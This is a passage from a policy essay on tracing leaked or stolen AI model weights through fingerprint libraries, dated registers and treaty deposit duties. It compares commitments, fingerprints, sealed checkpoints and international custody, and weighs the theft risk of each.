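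The registrar could make its dates easy to check by linking the entries. If Dₙ is entry number n with its date, the registrar calculates

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later value. If organisations in several countries saved the latest value every day, the registrar could not secretly insert an entry dated last year.

The registration date shows who registered a model first, but not who trained it. A thief could register stolen weights before their owner does. Developers can guard against this by registering commitments to checkpoints throughout training, since a thief with only the final weights couldn't produce the earlier files.

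### Rules for queries and appeals

Each participating country should name one authority that may query other countries' libraries. The authority should query them only for an actual investigation, such as one into a suspected theft or the appearance of a dangerous model. A company that suspects a theft could ask its own country's authority to send the query. Companies and journalists don't need library access to test claims about open-weight models, because they can compare the public files themselves.

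The query should contain the unknown file's fingerprint, a hash of the file and a short account of how investigators obtained the file. The authority making the query would also have to preserve the file so that others could repeat the measurement. Otherwise, someone could submit an invented fingerprint to search for information about a rival's model or to frame its developer.

The library could answer each query with one of four outcomes adapted from the IAEA's guidance: a match, a possible relationship, no match or an inconclusive result. It should also report the method used, the method's tested error rates and which models the library covered that day. As with comparisons in secure hardware, it should normally withhold exact scores and limit repeated queries.

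In a crisis, an authority may need to know within hours whether it can rule out a source. The library could give it a confidential preliminary answer, but neither should name the developer publicly until another team has repeated the comparison. Every query and answer should go into a log linked in the same way as the register, so that independent auditors could see whether officials had run unauthorised searches or deleted an embarrassing result.

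If a library reports a match, the developer should be able to see the method and measurements and offer another explanation, such as a shared public base model. The developer could also supply earlier checkpoints. Whoever hears the developer's appeal should not work for the library or the authority that sent the query. If the file came from an intelligence source, approved experts from more than one country could examine it in private, much as May and colleagues suggested for classified nuclear data.

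Independent repetition should include a second method as well as a second laboratory. Two laboratories running the same program can expose tampering or a mistake in handling the files, but a flaw in the program would mislead both. For example, one team could use AWM and the other the robust independence test of Zhu and colleagues.

Under these rules, a government could still give a false answer about its own company. To check for this, other countries could send disguised descendants of models they know are in its library, without saying which queries were tests. This would catch an incompetent library or one that lied routinely. It would be much less likely to catch a government that lied only about its most secret model, because the other countries would have no descendant of that model to send. If every deposit has a dated commitment in the international register, the government could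 also give a zero-knowledge proof that it compared the queried file with every registered deposit. The proof would not cover models that the government had never registered.

Governments could practise all of this now with open-weight models. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, a network of experts, has run exercises on using national nuclear libraries to identify material, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *EU-US Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Joint Statement*. In an AI version, each national team could receive 20 models to treat as its own holdings. The organisers would then send disguised descendants of these models, along with some files whose source no team held, and measure how quickly and accurately the teams answered.

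## Should international agreements require deposits?

Exercises with open-weight models need only volunteers, but a library of closed models would need deposits from companies and governments that have reasons to refuse. An international agreement could make those deposits compulsory.

### What treaty proposals ask for

The closest proposal to a deposit requirement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a run. That is about a third of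 what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training beforehand, and the country concerned must give the coalition's technical body checkpoints on request, including the finished model.

Those checkpoints would be enough for any of the weight comparisons described so far. But their purpose in the draft is to let the technical body watch for dangerous capabilities. The article doesn't require the body to keep them or compare them with unknown files, and it leaves the details to an unwritten annex. It also forbids inspectors from removing data from the training facility.

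The duty would miss the models that thieves most want. The article requires checkpoints only from new runs, but because the draft bans larger runs, the most capable models would be those trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. If someone stole a closed model from this group and trained it further, the technical body would have no sample of the original. Requiring a fingerprint of every existing model above the threshold would fill this gap.

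*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model registry that is more like a library. It would list each model's fingerprint with its creator, its test results and the computing power used to train it, partly so that governments could recognise the model later. The paper presents the registry as one option for states and leaves open where it would be kept. Its "fingerprint" seems to be an exact identifier, because encrypting a model gives it a new fingerprint in a scheme the paper describes for AI-controlled weapons. If so, governments could not use these fingerprints to recognise a fine-tuned copy.

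*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier registry proposal, would have developers report a model's size, training compute, data, architecture, security and test results to their national government. Its summary of the required information includes no weights, checkpoints or fingerprints. Developers would report before public deployment, so a model that leaked while still in internal use might be missing from the registry. They could also register several models as one family and give full details for only the most capable, but a fingerprint library would need a separate fingerprint for each training run in the family.

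Even so, such a registry would help attribution by showing which models a library lacks. McKernon and colleagues want parameter counts accurate to within 10%, which would let investigators quickly rule out many models as the source of an unmodified file.

Other proposals concentrate on catching forbidden training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, none of which is a deposit of weights. The closest is an inspection of the developer, with interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly a code review. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers keeping track of chips, logging their work and repeating some of it on trusted machines.

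It also covers checking that the model a company submits for testing is the one it trained or deployed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full paper behind the summary, describes how secure hardware would hash the weights during the test and again during deployment, and how inspectors would repeat part of the training run to link it to the hash. The paper estimates that this is one to four years away. If an agreement already required these hashes, a registrar could date them and keep them for attribution at almost no extra cost.

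### What existing laws require

The European Union has the strongest power of access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request information about a general-purpose model or evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says evaluators can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

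The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) goes further, since access may include the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Evaluators could probably measure a fingerprint with this access. But each request for access needs its own decision, suited to the aims of that evaluation, and the article on access doesn't require the company to leave a copy of the weights with the Commission.

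American state laws mostly require documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act's text, from the New York State Senate, defines "critical safety incident" to include some thefts of weights. The state could therefore learn of a theft but have nothing to compare with a file that appeared later.

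Two other parts of the RAISE Act could be adapted for a library. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. These summaries might reveal that an unreleased model exists. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the full version for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. That rule covers documents, but legislators could write a similar one for weights.

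These laws also leave out many models. The legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require further legislation.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers file information about the algorithm rather than depositing the weights. The measures also don't apply to models that an organisation uses only internally, so the filings would not give a library a full list of Chinese models.

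### The case for compulsory deposits

The argument for requiring deposits begins with the need for samples of closed models. Collecting them in advance avoids two problems with waiting until a file appears and then ordering the likely developer to compare it. Such an order might work on a domestic developer, but the developer could have deleted the weights by then, and a foreign developer could ignore the order.

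The argument also depends on some developers not volunteering. Honest companies have a reason to take part, because a deposit could clear them of suspicion. But a company that secretly built its model on a rival's weights has a strong reason to stay out, and so does a government with a secret programme. A voluntary library would therefore tend to lack the models that investigators most need.

When deposits are voluntary, a company may leave its model out because of cost, secrecy or neglect. If an agreement makes them compulsory, the omission is a violation, and a government can investigate it before any file leaks.

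The most ambitious claim is that a file that matches nothing in the library would be evidence of undeclared training. As the earlier calculations showed, that evidence is strong only if the library covers nearly all declared models.

Undeclared training isn't always a violation, however. The file might come from a country outside the agreement or predate it, and weights contain no reliable date. The training run might also have been too small to report. A common rule of thumb for the compute C needed to train a model is

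C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. Suppose an unmatched file has 1 billion parameters. If its developer trained it on 1 trillion tokens, C is about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the MIRI draft would not require a report. With 10 trillion tokens, C would be 6 × 10²² FLOP and the developer would have needed approval. Investigators can count the parameters, but they can only estimate the amount of training data from how well the model performs.

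Large models are clearer cases. A model with 70 billion parameters passes the reporting threshold after training on about 24 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for a model that size. If such a model performs well and matches nothing in the library, its developer almost certainly trained it past the threshold, though the training may have happened before the agreement or outside it.

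The case for requiring deposits is therefore strongest for large models, under an agreement that also covers older models and most of the countries able to train new ones.

### Objections

A duty to deposit would bind only honest states, because a secret programme will deposit nothing, and no kind of deposit can solve this. But honest deposits would still let investigators rule out declared models. If the secret programme began with a declared model, its model should match that one. If it trained from scratch, the lack of a match could help justify an inspection. In both cases, investigators would need other evidence to work out which country was responsible.

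The risk of theft is a more serious objection to storing full weights. As an illustration, suppose that 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing their best model to a thief. On average, thieves would steal

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 models per year

A central store with copies of all 20 models and the same 2% chance of a break-in would add another 0.4 stolen models to the expected loss, doubling it. Worse, a single break-in would give the thief all 20. The store would need to be far more secure than the developers for this risk to be small, and other countries would have to believe that it was. Depositing commitments and compact fingerprints instead of the models avoids nearly all of this risk.

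Perhaps few important files will ever surface. No public count of stolen frontier weights appears to exist, so nobody can say how often a government would use the library. If leaks are rare, an expensive deposit system would be hard to justify for attribution alone. A cheap system could still be worthwhile because its records have other uses. The commitments could show that a company had deployed the model it submitted for testing, and saved checkpoints could settle disputes like the one over Solar Open.

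Chip monitoring might also detect a violation much sooner, because it can catch a forbidden training run in progress, whereas a library is useful only after somebody obtains the resulting file. If a government could afford only one, chip monitoring would be the better choice for preventing dangerous training.

But chip monitoring has gaps. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. They call detection unclear at 1,000 chips and say that it may become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that 16 H100s would take two years, or 730 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would take

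730 × 16 / 1,000 ≈ 12 days

and 100 chips would take about four months. A hidden cluster that inspectors might well miss could therefore reach the draft's limit quickly. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide one, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water and buying through shell companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six layers. Deposits could add another layer because they rely on a different kind of evidence, leaked or stolen copies of models. Even a programme that hides all its chips can lose a copy of its model through a spy, a defector or a careless employee.

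Chip monitoring would also make the library more complete. If data centres log their training runs, inspectors can check that every large run has led to a deposit. Without those logs, inspectors would have to rely much more on developers to say how many models exist.

Finally, fingerprinting methods may fail on new architectures, which might have symmetries that current methods don't handle. The best protection is to require developers to keep the weights, so that they can measure the weights again with a better method.

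The MIRI draft would limit training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and it counts architectures as techniques. As a further safeguard, its technical body could refuse to approve a new architecture until independent researchers had shown that a fingerprint works on it. Secret programmes would ignore the list, but a large unknown model with an unapproved architecture would be suspicious even without a fingerprint.

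### Four possible duties

An agreement could require any of four kinds of deposit, listed here from least to most intrusive:

| Duty | Leaked copy of a declared model | Fine-tuned descendant of a declared model | Secret state model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only | Match if the copy is exact | Usually no match | No match, but this is almost no evidence |
| Compact fingerprints | Probable match | Usually a match | No match, which is moderate evidence of an undeclared source |
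| Sealed national checkpoints | Strong match if the right country opens its store | Usually a strong match, on the same condition | No match, which is stronger evidence if every country cooperates |
| Weights in international custody | Strong match | Usually a strong match | No match, which is equally strong evidence and needs no further cooperation |

If an agreement requires only commitments, each developer registers a dated hash of every important checkpoint and keeps the weights. If a thief quantises or fine-tunes a declared model, the altered copy's hash normally won't match the registered one, so the investigator has to ask likely developers to compare the copy with their own weights. The commitment would prevent those developers from substituting other weights, but it would not help the investigator work out which developers to ask.

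Compact fingerprints can usually identify the likely source in both cases. Their false-match rates are still too uncertain to support a public accusation, so a match should lead to a comparison of full weights.

Sealed national checkpoints would make this follow-up compulsory. Each country would store its developers' checkpoints on disconnected drives in a guarded room, with cameras and seals that show any tampering. Nuclear inspectors already use similar seals, and the IAEA has more than 23,000 in place, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. After a challenge, the host country would unseal the relevant checkpoint and compare it with the unknown file in secure hardware, and the other countries would learn only the result.

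Investigators could use fingerprints to identify the likely source first, then ask one country to open one store. That country could still refuse or delay, so the agreement should set a deadline and treat a refusal as a violation. Without fingerprints, investigators would not know which country to challenge and might have to ask every country.

International custody removes that problem because the custodian already has the weights and could try several methods on the day the file appeared, without asking the suspected country. For the leaked copy and the fine-tuned descendant, the search is faster and harder to obstruct, but the comparison is no better than with sealed national checkpoints.

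The secret state model shows how little the most intrusive duty adds. Suppose that investigators initially give an unknown file a 10% chance of coming from an undeclared source, and that the library covers 95% of declared models. Suppose also that commitments recognise only 10% of the files that come from deposited models, because thieves alter the rest. For illustration, let fingerprints detect 90% and full weights 99%. After a non-match, the probability of an undeclared source would be:

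| Deposit | Detection rate | Probability after a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 10% | 11% |
| Compact fingerprints | 90% | 43% |
| Full weights, in national or international custody | 99% | 65% |

Depositing fingerprints instead of commitments brings the largest gain and sacrifices very little secrecy. Depositing full weights improves the result further, and by the same amount whether a country or an international body holds them, provided that every country cooperates. None of these deposits identifies the state responsible. A guilty government could open all its declared checkpoints and truthfully report that none matched.

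A secret model built on somebody else's weights could mislead investigators. If a state stole a declared American model and fine-tuned it, investigators would probably trace the result to the American developer under every duty except commitments. They would be right about the model's descent, but the victim of the theft could come under suspicion.

An agreement should therefore first require commitments and a duty to keep the weights. This is a small burden on developers, and delay does permanent harm because nobody can later prove that a file existed on a given date if it hadn't been registered by then. Compact fingerprints should follow once blind trials have measured their error rates on large models. Sealed national checkpoints make sense for the most capable models in an agreement that already monitors chips. Requiring full weights in international custody would be a mistake at present,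 because the extra speed and independence don't justify the risk that a single theft could expose every frontier model.

### What each party would have to accept

Developers would have to tell the registrar about their unreleased models, whose existence many keep secret. They would also need to keep old weights for years, compute new fingerprints on request and include abandoned models. Because a long series of checkpoints takes up a lot of storage, the agreement should set how often developers must save one. The burden would be very small for open-weight models, since their weights are already public.

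Governments would have to decide how the agreement should treat military and intelligence models. If it exempts them, an unmatched file could come from a lawful secret project, so a non-match would no longer be good evidence of a violation. But governments may refuse to join if it covers them on the same terms as commercial models. The MIRI draft already makes some allowance for sensitive data centres, where foreign inspectors could have less physical access and more of the monitoring could be automated.

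Commitments offer a partial solution, because a government can commit to a classified model without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI-controlled weapons, in which a military commits to its records immediately and reveals them later, perhaps after a conflict. They also point out that a hash tree can hide how many items a commitment covers. For four checkpoints with hashes h₁ to h₄, the government would publish only

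r = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is a hash function. To prove later that the third checkpoint was included, it would reveal that checkpoint together with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). Anyone could then recompute r. The government could fill unused places in the tree with random numbers, so that r didn't reveal how many models it had. With 512 places, the proof for one checkpoint would need only nine extra hashes.

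This hides the number of models but makes it harder for other countries to check that none are missing. They would have to accept either less certainty about classified models or some inspection of the data centres where governments train them.

Rival states have agreed to exchange sensitive technical data before. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during flight tests. That data showed how the missiles flew, but a copy of a model's weights is the model itself, so the precedent supports sharing fingerprints much more than sharing weights.

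Countries that query other countries' libraries would have to answer queries to their own on the same terms. If a government could search foreign libraries while refusing searches of its own, its rivals would have little reason to deposit anything.

All parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a non-match. A non-match is too weak as evidence to justify sanctions, because the file could come from a non-member or from a declared model that the method missed. It could reasonably lead to requests for information first, and then to an inspection if other evidence pointed to a particular country.

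The United States and China would have to accept inspections that they couldn't block. In the MIRI draft, challenge inspections are approved by an executive council whose active decisions must be unanimous. The two countries would be its first members, so either could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Each could still use its own intelligence services, but an unmatched file might then lead to an accusation that no neutral inspector could check.
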